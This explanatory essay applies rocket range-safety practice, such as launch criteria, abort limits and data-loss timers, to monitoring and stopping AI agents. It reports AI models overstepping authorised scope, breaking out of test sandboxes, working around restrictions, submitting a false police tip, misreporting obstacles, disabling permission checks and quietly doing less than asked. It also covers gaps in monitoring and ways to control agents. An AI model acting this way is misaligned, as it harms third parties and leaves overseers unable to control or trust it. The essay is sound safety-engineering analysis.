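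The rollout began on April 24 and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version had been in general use for about three days.

OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement. This brings its process closer to a launch poll, in which one person's "no-go" is enough to stop the count. Giving every tester a permanent veto would stop nearly every release, because large companies have many testers and almost any new model will feel wrong to one of them. But a doubt can hold a release without ending it. On Artemis II, the range's "no-go" lasted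 only until engineers had tested the link. OpenAI could have asked its testers for examples of what felt off and written a quick test from them.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a release because of a model's behaviour. On September 28, the company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful in an agent, but a persistent agent that meets a restriction may look for a way around it.

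Kanchwala reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it reported its actions properly. An agent that oversteps its authority is more dangerous if it also fails to report its actions properly, because it is then much harder to correct.

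Comparing a model with its predecessor is practical because the company has already tested both. But a limit set this way changes with every release. If the previous model behaved badly, a new one can pass by behaving just as badly, and if the company tolerates a small decline each time, the declines add up. The Shuttle's limit of 33 degrees, by contrast, did not depend on how cold it had been at the last launch.

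OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) says that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions in Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. So a decline in how well a model reported on its work counted against one release but did not prevent the next. The second decline may well have been milder, and the instructions may have been enough to make up for it, but outsiders would need a published limit to check.

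OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets separate conditions for research, use inside the company and release to the public. Models stay in contained environments during research, and OpenAI tests their alignment for internal use. The check for internal use resembles the separate "go" for fuelling a rocket. A model can do harm as soon as a company's own staff give it access to their systems, so a check just before public release would come too late to prevent that harm. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

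### Isolation that nobody had checked

Tests need starting criteria too, because a test of a dangerous ability can itself do damage. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where anyone could have downloaded it.

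In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly, although it found no attempt to hide what they did. But the tests were safe only if the models were cut off from the internet, which the company had assumed without checking. Telling the models that nothing was real made this mistake worse because it gave them a reason to take actions they might otherwise have refused.

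The lightning standard would not allow such an assumption, because it requires a working instrument in the right place before a team can rely on the absence of bad readings. An equivalent check for isolation is easy to build. A small program inside the test environment tries to connect to outside addresses, and the test cannot begin if any attempt succeeds. The check takes seconds and would probably have revealed a simple configuration error like Anthropic's.

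A check at the start would not have caught every failure of isolation. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind after an unreleased model had reached external systems during an internal cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, writes that the model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A check at the start can find an existing gap in isolation, but a capable model may create one later, so the check has to continue for as long as the model runs.

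OpenAI now similarly trains models in environments without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. For research work, staff can also give a command that stops a model's output within 35 seconds. Anthropic went further in one respect by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October 2026, after finding that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites.

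### Three criteria for the server agents

The company with 2,000 server agents plans a rehearsal before it lets them work for customers. The agents will maintain copies of typical servers, filled with made-up data, on a test network. The company writes three criteria. The first must hold before the rehearsal can start, the second before the release, and the third before an agent may delete files on a customer's server. All the figures are illustrative.

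| | Isolation of the test network | Harm in the rehearsal | Working backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quantity** | Connections from each test machine to 20 outside addresses and one inside address | Harmful actions, found by comparing each test server before and after | Age of the server's latest backup, and time since the company last restored one successfully |
| **Limit** | No outside connection succeeds, and every inside connection does | None in 10 million actions | At most 24 hours old, and at most 7 days since a successful restore |
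| **Period** | In the 10 minutes before the rehearsal, then every minute until it ends | In the 14 days before release, with the same model, instructions and permissions | When the agent receives permission to delete, then once a day |
| **If data are missing** | No-go | The actions concerned do not count towards the 10 million | No permission to delete on that server |
| **Reason** | Agents that believe they are in a test could damage real servers | A flaw in the model is probably present in all 2,000 copies | The tolerance of five harmful actions assumes that engineers can repair the servers from backups |
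| **Waiver** | Never | Never | For one server at a time, if its customer agrees in writing before the final poll |

The inside address in the first criterion serves the same purpose as the working field mill. If the checking program crashed and made no connections at all, it would report no successful outside connections, which looks like perfect isolation. But the inside connection would fail too, so the company would know that the program was broken. Repeating the check every minute limits the damage from a connection that opens later, but the agents can still take about 1,667 actions between checks.

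The second criterion covers the whole system as the company will release it. If an engineer changes the agents' instructions after the rehearsal, the rehearsal no longer counts. That will annoy people who consider their change trivial. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, and afterwards concluded that there was no such thing as a "small" launch.

Only the third criterion allows a waiver, because the customer who would bear the loss can accept the risk, for example on a server that holds only temporary files. The company cannot ask everyone on the internet to accept the risk of a leaking test network.

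Just before the release, the company polls the people responsible for testing, security, backups and customer support, and each must say "go". A tester who thinks the agents are behaving oddly can say "no-go" without proof, and the release then waits until someone has investigated. Once the poll has begun, nobody can grant a waiver.

Even a perfect rehearsal leaves considerable risk. At the normal rate of 100,000 actions an hour, 10 million actions take just over four days. If none of them is harmful, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate below about 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence. Because the fleet takes 2.4 million actions a day, this still allows up to about 0.7 harmful actions a day. The calculation also assumes that the actions are independent and that the test servers resemble the real ones. A flaw that only appears with one customer's unusual software could stay hidden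 throughout the rehearsal and then affect every copy that meets that software. A longer rehearsal without harmful actions would lower the statistical limit, but no rehearsal will include every situation found on customers' servers.

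## Setting the limits that stop a running system

No rehearsal reveals every fault, so engineers also set limits for when a rocket is flying or software is running. Deciding where to set those limits is difficult.

The FAA guide to flight abort rules describes how to set limits by working backwards from the harm. Engineers map every path on which the rocket could still do something useful, simulate how a broken rocket would leave those paths, and add up the delays in stopping it. Then they set the limit early enough for the abort to take effect before debris can reach people.

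### Where the rocket may go

Setting the limits starts with simulated flights. Some follow the plan, with normal variation in wind, engine performance and launch time. Others go off plan but could still achieve at least one of the mission's objectives, which is all the FAA requires of a "useful mission". A rocket that heads slightly the wrong way might qualify if a later correction could bring its satellite to the right orbit.

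A flight path can meet a mission's objectives and still be too dangerous for the public. For example, some paths from Florida over the densely populated coast of West Africa could exceed the limit on expected casualties. The operator removes such paths from the permitted region before drawing any limits for stopping a flight.

Engineers also need to know where a rocket on each path would come down. Range safety tracks the instantaneous impact point, the place where the rocket would land if its thrust stopped at that moment. This point can be far from the rocket's current position, because a fast rocket that loses power travels a long way before it hits the ground.

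In an invented example, a rocket is 30 km up and 20 km from the launch pad. It is climbing at 600 metres per second and moving away from the pad at 800 metres per second. If we ignore the air and the curve of the Earth, the time it would take to fall to the ground without thrust is:

(600 + √(600² + 2 × 9.8 × 30,000)) ÷ 9.8 ≈ 161 seconds

In that time it would travel another 128 km, so its impact point is about 148 km from the pad. If the engines add 20 metres per second to its horizontal speed during the next second, the impact point moves more than 3 km further out. The impact point can therefore cross a town while the rocket is still far from the town, and cutting the thrust stops the point from moving.

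Real systems use better formulas, some of which account for air resistance. The FAA tells operators to use the same formula in planning and in flight, because otherwise the line on the map and the moving point might not match.

Debris from a breakup spreads out, so engineers also draw a footprint around the places where it could land. The footprint must contain every hazardous fragment with at least 97% confidence, which is much stricter than containing 97% of the fragments because a single hazardous fragment outside it counts as a failure. Engineers then extend the footprint to cover effects such as explosions, toxic clouds and fragments that bounce.

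### Buffers and delays

Engineers simulate the fastest credible malfunction to find out how quickly a flight can go wrong. This is usually a guidance fault that turns the rocket as sharply as it can without breaking up. They start the fault at many moments in the flight, often at least once a second near populated areas. The simulations show how far the rocket strays in the first few seconds, and the last moment at which the flight could be stopped with the debris still missing people.

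The space between the useful flights and the limit is called a buffer. It must be at least as wide as the distance a malfunctioning rocket can stray in a short time, typically five seconds. Larson, Ricketson and Wilde (2021) explain in *Workshop on Advisory Circular (AC) §450.108-1 Flight Abort Rule Development* that the buffer keeps noise in the data from triggering an abort and gives the abort system time to react, especially if a person makes the decision. The buffer's maximum width depends on the last safe moment in each simulation. The FAA summarizes the approach as "contain if you can, otherwise use risk". If people live so close to the path that no limit satisfies both width requirements, engineers compare the risks of different positions for the limit.

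Sometimes a limit can't separate dangerous failures from harmless ones because it uses the wrong measurement. The FAA simulated failures of a rocket launched from Wallops, a launch site in Virginia. On a chart of altitude against distance, the dangerous failures overlapped with the brief, harmless ones, because most of the dangerous ones went sideways, which the chart didn't show. On a map of impact points, the two groups were far enough apart to draw a line between them.

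The limit also has to allow for latency. A receiver takes time to work out the rocket's position, software takes time to filter the data and apply the rules, and the engines may produce some thrust after the command to shut down. Operators sometimes add a delay so that part of the vehicle can get clear. The FAA recommends diagramming every step and finding each delay to within a tenth of a second.

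Hardware delays usually total less than a second. If a safety officer makes the decision, the officer's response time is normally the longest delay and the hardest to predict. Operators should measure it with simulated malfunctions, because people tend to react more slowly when the rocket looked healthy just before it failed. Some officers train to act before the rocket reaches the limit, which makes their effective delay negative.

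Engineers use the total delay to decide how far to move the limit. In one FAA example, the last point at which debris would miss land comes 230 seconds after liftoff, and the total delay is 2 seconds. The limit therefore goes where the rocket will be at 228 seconds.

The FAA recommends setting a limit where an abort would do the least harm, and avoiding busy shipping lanes and air routes. The last permissible place is rarely the best one, since an abort there could cause nearly as much harm as the rules allow. Engineers must also compare simulated failures with and without the abort, and move the limit if stopping the rocket would endanger more people than letting it fly on.

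### Fixed limits

A fixed limit requires an abort whenever the rocket crosses it. Many missions need only three types:

| Limit | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Maximum altitude at each distance from the pad | A rocket that climbs without moving away from the launch site |
| Line on the map that the impact point may not cross | A rocket that veers to one side |
| Minimum altitude at each distance from the pad | A rocket that could hit the ground whole, with a lot of propellant left |

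Some launch sites also use lines that change during the flight, so that a rocket on the right course but moving too slowly violates a limit. A much simpler method is the "skyscreen", in which an observer watches the rocket through a frame strung with wires and radios the safety officer if the rocket strays outside the wires. It is usually a backup, because it works only in clear weather and while the rocket is close. The FAA advises operators to remove duplicate rules, since every extra rule makes the system more complicated.

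Every rule has to rely on information that will be available during the flight. "Abort if the rocket is going to endanger a town" is a reasonable aim, but it can't be used as a rule because it depends on knowing the future. The simulations turn that aim into something a computer or a person can check, such as the position of the impact point.

### Conditional limits before a populated area

Many rockets have to cross land before they reach orbit, and a fixed limit along the coast would mean destroying all of them. Engineers instead put a conditional limit there, which a rocket may cross only if chosen measurements of its health are within their expected ranges. Larson and colleagues call this a "health check", and its purpose is to end a faulty flight while the rocket is still over empty ocean.

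The measurements may include the pressure in the engines and tanks, the rocket's acceleration, how fast it is rotating and which way its impact point is moving. Before orbit, an important check is whether the rocket has enough thrust left to reach a safe orbit. Engineers take the expected ranges from simulations of acceptable flights and typically widen them by 20% to allow for uncertainty, though they can choose another margin where appropriate.

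On flights from Florida towards Europe or Africa, the limits are far apart over the open ocean, where a drifting rocket may still recover without endangering anyone. They narrow to a small gap with no buffer before the rocket reaches land. Once the rocket passes through this gap, operators usually disable the flight termination system, because an abort would no longer do much to protect people. Since there may be no later chance to stop the rocket, the check at the gap has to cover more than its position.

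Bermuda needs a limit with a different shape, so the range draws a conditional one in a ring around the island. A rocket with abnormal measurements must not enter the ring. Once a rocket is inside, the range should not abort the flight, because a rocket that keeps flying is likely to be safer for the islanders than one that breaks up near them.

### Stopping while it is still possible

An operator may also have to end the flight of a rocket that is on course, because heavy vibration, heat or a fast spin can disable the flight termination system. Before launch, the operator works out which failures could do this and whether the rocket could then cross a limit. If it could, or if the answer is uncertain, the rules require an abort before conditions exceed what the termination system can withstand. Losing tracking data creates a similar problem, because nobody can then tell whether the rocket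 has crossed a limit.

Anthropic uses something similar for its AI tests. In August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the whole task makes sense because a model that escapes its test environment may also escape the controls that could have stopped it.

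The company with 2,000 server agents could stop any copy that tries to switch off its own monitoring or close the connection that carries the stop command. Some of these attempts will be innocent. For example, an agent tidying a server's firewall might close that connection because it looks unused. But if the company waited to find out whether an attempt was innocent, it might no longer be able to stop the copy.

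### The "obviously erratic" rule

When a person can end the flight, a rule usually also lets them do so if the rocket is "obviously erratic". This rule is useful for failures that nobody foresaw, but an automatic system cannot apply it. The FAA also does not let operators rely on it in their safety analysis, because it is unclear exactly when a rocket becomes erratic. Two officers might disagree about a wobbling rocket or reach the same decision several seconds apart, so engineers cannot calculate how far the debris would travel.

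Engineers have to define "erratic" in measurable terms for the failures they can foresee, such as a high rate of rotation, growing oscillations, or an impact point that has stopped when it should be advancing. The FAA considers such rules much more reliable, both for protecting the public and for sparing good rockets.

An engineer at the server company should likewise be free to stop an agent that is behaving strangely. But people will see only a tiny fraction of the fleet's actions, so the company cannot assume that someone will notice a fault in time. When an engineer notices something odd, the company can look for a way to measure it and set a limit on it.

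### A healthy rocket on the wrong heading

On January 25, 2018, an Ariane 5 rocket lifted off from French Guiana on the wrong heading. It still put its two satellites into orbit, though not the planned one. The FAA cites this flight as an example of a mistake, usually a wrong value in the software, that sends a rocket the wrong way without damaging it.

US rules would let such a flight continue if the total risk to the public, calculated as if the wrong heading had been planned, stayed within the collective limit of 0.0001 expected casualties. Otherwise, the rocket has to be stopped before it reaches the point where the risk would exceed that limit. Nobody could do these calculations during a flight, so engineers analyse a range of possible headings beforehand and set the limits for stopping the rocket to match.

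The argument for tolerance is that a rocket with one wrong number in its software may be no more likely to explode than any other, whereas destroying it is certain to produce falling debris. This holds only if the mistake is unrelated to the rocket's condition. If the same fault had also damaged the engine controls, the usual failure probability would understate the risk.

The same test works for an AI agent up to a point. Suppose a customer asks for a frozen program to be restarted, and the agent installs a newer version instead. The company can consider whether it would have approved the upgrade if asked. If so, it may have no reason to stop the agent halfway through the installation, and stopping could leave the server in a worse state.

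But an agent's departure from its instructions often does reveal something about how it will behave next. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
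- getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits in the tool that fetches web pages for it

Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. A model that does this once may well do it again when the restriction matters more. Low impact is therefore a weaker reason for tolerance than it was for Ariane 5, especially when thousands of copies run the same model.

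### A false police tip

One of these cases shows how long it can take to detect a harmful action. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, 2026, the model submitted a tip through the form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

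The tip was marked as spam and never reached the investigators. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic took 72 days to discover it, on September 28, and another nine to tell the police, on October 7. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Launch engineers avoid such gaps by defining where the rocket may go, so everywhere else is outside the limits, including places nobody thought of. Defining everything an agent may do on the open web is harder, but a test like this one could have allowed the model to read pages and required approval before it sent anything.

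Submitting a form takes only a moment, so only a check before the model submitted it could have stopped the first false tip. Faster detection could have prevented more false tips, and it would have let Anthropic warn the police sooner.

One case took longer to come to light than the tip. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), one of the four break-ins during the company's cybersecurity tests dates from January 2026. A first search of about 141,000 test records found the other three but missed the set of records containing this one. Staff found that set in August while gathering material to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious as the first four.

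These searches were thorough, but they looked for harm that had already happened. A limit can stop a system only if someone checks it while the system is running. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's October suspension of live internet access for its internal evaluations will last until the company has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Working detection is therefore a go/no-go criterion for internet access.

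### Limits on access, spending and actions

The server company begins with three fixed limits for its agents. As before, the figures are illustrative.

| | Limit | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Only the server named in the current task | Work on the wrong customer's server |
| **Spending** | $100 a day for each customer | Repeated purchases of storage for a disk that keeps filling up |
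| **Actions** | 60 an hour for each copy, 20% above the normal 50 | A copy stuck in a fast loop |

If a copy of the model tries to exceed a limit, the software that runs its commands blocks the action and stops that copy. The company does not rely on written instructions for this, because instructions work only if the model follows them. The access limit applies to the server that a connection reaches, because a shortened link can hide its destination.

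An agent could delete the right customer's database at a normal pace, without spending money or crossing any of these limits. The company therefore adds a conditional limit before dangerous steps, which are deleting a database, shutting down a server, and changing who can reach one. A separate program checks that the task calls for the step, that the server still meets the criterion on backups, and that the amount of data affected is within the expected range. If any check fails, the step does not go ahead and the copy stops.

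A 20% margin may be too narrow for that last check. Engine pressure varies little from one good flight to the next, but one customer's database may be a thousand times larger than another's. The company would do better to set a separate range for each server, based on past work on that server, and to require a person's approval for work on a server with no history.

### Thirty minutes to stop 2,000 copies

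These checks will not catch everything, so the company also has to work out how quickly it must be able to stop the whole fleet. Suppose a fault makes 1 action in 10,000 harmful. The fleet takes 100,000 actions an hour, so it does 10 harmful things an hour, or one every six minutes on average. The company tolerates five:

time available = 5 harmful actions ÷ 10 per hour = 30 minutes

The 30 minutes start when the fault appears and have to cover detection, decision and stopping. In the company's first plan, a program compares each server with its earlier state every five minutes, and an on-call engineer has ten minutes to respond to an alarm.

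| Part of the delay | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Until the first harmful action, on average | 6 |
| Until the next comparison finds it | Up to 5 |
| Until the engineer has decided | Up to 10 |
| Until the stop has reached every copy | 1 |
| **Total** | **Up to 22, on average** |

This leaves a buffer of eight minutes if the comparison detects every harmful action. But harmful actions do not occur at regular intervals. Up to 16 minutes may pass between the first one and the stop, and the agents would take an average of 2.7 more harmful actions in that time. If the actions are independent, there is about a 13% chance of at least five more, which would exceed the tolerance. Giving the engineer five minutes instead of ten reduces that chance to about 4%.

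A more serious fault leaves much less time:

| Share of actions that are harmful | Harmful actions per hour | Time until the fifth, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 30 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 3 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 18 seconds |
| All of them | 100,000 | 0.18 seconds |

An engineer on call cannot respond in 18 seconds, and even an automatic stop would be too late if it took a minute to reach every copy. Launch engineers can plan for the fastest credible malfunction because a rocket breaks up if it turns too sharply. A fleet of agents has no physical limit on how fast it can do damage, so the company has to impose a limit itself.

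The company allows the whole fleet no more than five dangerous steps in any 30 minutes, and any further ones wait for a person's approval. Even if the first five are all harmful and happen within the same second, the company has 30 minutes to stop the fleet before a sixth can go ahead without approval. Legitimate work may have to wait, and if customers need hundreds of these steps a day, the company will have to employ people to approve them. The cap also doesn't cover kinds of dangerous step that the company didn't think to list.

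## Deciding what happens when monitoring data are lost

When a rocket's tracking data stop, nobody can tell whether it has crossed a flight safety limit, and at first nobody knows why the data stopped.

The FAA's guide to flight abort rules lists several possible causes of lost data, which can all look the same on a safety officer's screen. The rocket may be passing through a known gap in radio coverage, or a sensor may have failed on a rocket that is otherwise flying well. The rocket may already have broken up, in which case a destruct command would change nothing. But the fault that cut off the data may also be sending bad data to the guidance system, or a motor may have broken away and be flying on its own. Veering off course can also cut off the data.

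Both ending the flight and waiting can hurt people. Debris from ending a healthy flight endangers ships and aircraft, even over the open ocean, while waiting gives a failing rocket time to reach a town. The FAA's solution is a data-loss timer, which starts counting down when all tracking data disappear. If it reaches zero before the data return, the flight ends, whatever the rocket's condition. Engineers choose the timer's length before launch, so nobody has to guess the cause of an outage while it is happening.

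### The longest and shortest acceptable timer

The timer must run out before a malfunctioning rocket could reach a limit. To find the longest time they can allow, engineers reuse the malfunctions they simulated when setting the limits. They discard the simulations in which the rocket breaks up before crossing a limit, and in the rest they measure the time from the start of the failure to the crossing. Then they group these times by when the failure began and take the shortest in each group.

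The minimum wait before an abort depends on how long ordinary outages last, such as the time a satellite navigation receiver needs to find its signal again. The FAA advises waiting at least until there is 99% confidence that the data would have returned after an ordinary outage. Aborting a normal flight is riskier than letting it continue, so an abort makes sense only once an outage has lasted long enough to suggest a real failure.

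In an invented example, engineers simulate four malfunctions that begin 100 seconds after liftoff. Three take the rocket across a limit, after 9.7, 11.2 and 14.5 seconds. In the fourth, the rocket breaks up after 4 seconds without reaching a limit. The shortest time to a limit is 9.7 seconds, which the engineers round down to 9. If 99% of ordinary outages end within 3 seconds, the timer should be between 3 and 9 seconds.

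Sometimes the lower bound is above the upper bound, so no timer is acceptable. The operator then has to refine the analysis, move the limits or change the mission.

Both bounds assume that the rocket was on its normal path, with nobody underneath, when the data stopped. The FAA recommends different rules for other situations:

| Situation when the data stop | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Off the normal path, but still able to do something useful | In the simplest method, wait only as long as the signal normally takes to return, usually a second or less | The rocket may reach a limit much sooner |
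| Too far off for any useful mission | Abort at once, unless debris could land on a populated area | The mission has nothing to gain from waiting |
| Over a populated area on the planned route | Wait until a normal flight would have left the area, plus a few seconds | Aborting a healthy rocket would drop debris on people |
| No longer able to reach a limit, for instance in orbit | Do not abort because of lost data | An abort would protect nobody |

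Some automatic systems cannot determine whether the rocket was on its normal path when the data stopped. Their designers have to assume that the rocket was already at the edge of a limit, and use the shortest time it could take to reach a populated area from there. That time may be too short to be practical unless they move the limits farther from people.

### The Electron flight

A timer of this kind ended Rocket Lab's first Electron flight in May 2017, after a contractor had left error correction off in its ground equipment. In a two-month investigation, Rocket Lab reviewed more than 25,000 channels of flight data. Chief executive Peter Beck blamed "an incorrect tick box" in a statement SpaceNews published.

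The stop worked. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017), Electron's onboard termination system shuts down the engines. Rocket Lab made no major changes to the rocket, and The Space Review reports that the next 11 launches all succeeded. This fits the company's account that the first rocket was healthy, though it doesn't prove the rocket would have reached orbit.

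The FAA published its guide four years later, and a timer that followed it might not have saved the flight either. Engineers estimate the length of ordinary outages from equipment that is set up correctly, so their estimates are a poor guide to how long a wrong setting will corrupt the data. Testing the monitor before launch is better protection. Sending a weak test signal through the contractor's equipment would probably have exposed the wrong setting.

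A second source of data could also have helped, since Rocket Lab's own receivers had good data throughout. The FAA lets operators continue a flight on substitute data that show the rocket is still flying normally, but clear rules must define which data are required. Range safety would need to be cautious about the launch company's receivers, because the company wants the flight to continue. It is safer to test the receivers and decide beforehand when to trust them than to accept the company's assurance during an outage.

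Because the timer ended the flight, nobody could overlook the fault in the monitor. Losing the mission was expensive for Rocket Lab, but the company found the cause within about two months and put corrective procedures in place. If the flight had continued without usable tracking, the wrong setting might have remained until a rocket actually went off course.

### AI monitors that failed unnoticed

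Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes what can happen when a monitor fails and operations continue. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not protect the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access.

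A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received no record of flagged conversations. An empty log looks the same whether the contractors are all harmless or the logging is broken.

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it later checked them with another model, which rated 1,197 as high risk. Most of these came from the company's own teams or from people testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but said the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

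In another case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led this agent to start others with their permission checks turned off, and one of those agents deleted a large number of computing jobs. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), people discovered the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without records. It now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks.

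OpenAI has a much smaller gap in the monitoring of its internal coding agents. IT Brief Australia reports that less than 0.1% of the traffic is unmonitored, mainly in custom-built or local setups. That traffic could still carry a large share of the risk, because someone may also have given the agents in those setups unusual permissions.

### Sessions that nobody reviews

A monitor can also work as planned and still miss most of what happens. According to ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors of its internal traffic covered all the extended reasoning from the most common kinds of agent. Another, which also included the prompts, covered 25% of the high-impact actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools. Filters then passed about 50 cases a week to people.

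A monitor that reads a random 0.2% of sessions in full has a 1 in 500 chance of reading any given harmful session. About 346 harmful sessions would have to occur before it had an even chance of reading at least one. Sampling can show how common a problem is, but it produces no monitoring data on the sessions it skips.

Anthropic wrote in its August 31 post that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the fact. It has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models as agents. It is also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

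Even complete data don't help if nobody looks at them. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while they searched for training data that looks harmless but makes a model misbehave. One agent objected to inventing new techniques, so it wrote in the notebook that it would only refine old ones and kept working. Others followed its example. The automated scores looked normal, and three days passed before someone wondered why progress was slow and read the notebook.

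A timer that only checks whether data are arriving would not have caught this. The commentary suggests regularly testing a monitor with planted examples it should catch, and treating a miss as a failure of the monitor. Such tests could have revealed the missing classifier flags long before eleven months had passed. They would have helped less in the notebook case, unless someone had thought to test for agents that quietly do less than they were asked.

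### Permissions that expire

An AI operator can build a data-loss timer from permissions that expire. The operator grants the agent access for a short period and renews it only while monitoring data keep arriving. If the data stop, the access expires. This works even when one network failure cuts off both the monitoring data and the stop command, because expiry doesn't depend on a message getting through. The software that controls access has to enforce the expiry, since a faulty agent may not stop itself.

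Some of this is already used in computer security. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic makes privileged cloud accounts authenticate again every hour. Anthropic says it has also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to sensitive systems. Hourly authentication limits how long a thief can use a stolen login, but it works as a data-loss timer only if renewal also depends on working monitoring.

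The main text of Anthropic's August 31 post sets no limit on how long a model may run if the classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment stops working.

### A timer for the server agents

The server company has 30 minutes to stop its fleet, the time in which a fault affecting 1 in 10,000 actions would cause the five harmful actions it tolerates. A rocket's limits already allow for latency, but these 30 minutes must include the stop itself. The company reserves nine minutes for the on-call engineer to decide how to stop the copies and one for the stop to reach them all, which leaves at most 20 minutes for the timer. If 99% of outages end within 4 minutes, the timer should run for at least that long. These figures are illustrative.

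The choice within that range makes a large difference. The following figures assume that the fault begins just as the data stop, and that harmful actions are independent:

| Timer | Until every copy has stopped | Harmful actions, on average | Chance of more than five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 14 minutes | 2.3 | 3% |
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 2.5 | 4% |
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 3.3 | 12% |
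| 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 5.0 | 38% |

The fault may also have begun before the data stopped. The company compares its servers with their previous state every five minutes, so a fault that starts just after one comparison could go unseen until the data stop. With a 20-minute timer, the copies could then run for 35 minutes after the fault began.

The company chooses a 5-minute timer. If an outage happened every day, no more than about four a year would last long enough to stop the fleet. If outages often lasted 25 minutes, no timer would work, and the company would have to improve its monitoring or run fewer copies. With 1,000 copies, the same fault would take 60 minutes to cause five harmful actions, so the timer could be as long as 50 minutes.

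A fault that makes 1 action in 1,000 harmful would cause five harmful actions in about three minutes, before even the shortest acceptable timer ran out. So the company blocks dangerous steps, such as deleting a database, as soon as the monitoring data stop. Routine work may continue until the timer runs out. If a copy was already doing something its customer had not asked for, the company revokes its access immediately. A copy halfway through an update may finish it but may not start another.

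Each copy's access lasts 15 minutes, and the company renews it every minute while data arrive. After 5 minutes without data, the engineer gets an alarm and can stop the copies in an orderly way. If the engineer does nothing, or the stop command cannot get through, all access will have expired 10 minutes after the alarm.

Before each comparison, the company also deliberately makes a harmful change on a test server that no customer uses. If the comparison misses the change, the timer starts even though data are still arriving.

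The program that renews access can also crash, which would stop all 2,000 copies within 15 minutes even if they are working properly. The company can run a second renewal program on separate equipment, but the two should not share a settings file, because one wrong setting could disable both.

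## Weighing false aborts against missed ones

If the program that renews the agents' access crashes and stops 2,000 healthy copies, that is a false abort. The company could guard against this by making the fleet harder to stop, but then a real fault might run longer, or nothing might stop it at all. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how often the monitors are wrong.

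### The break-even probability

Suppose the evidence gives a probability p that a system will do harm if it continues. C is the cost of a false abort, and L is the loss that an abort would prevent. If the operator aborts, the average cost of being wrong is (1 − p) × C. If the operator lets the system continue, it is p × L. Aborting is better when the second figure is larger, which gives this rule:

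abort if p > C ÷ (C + L)

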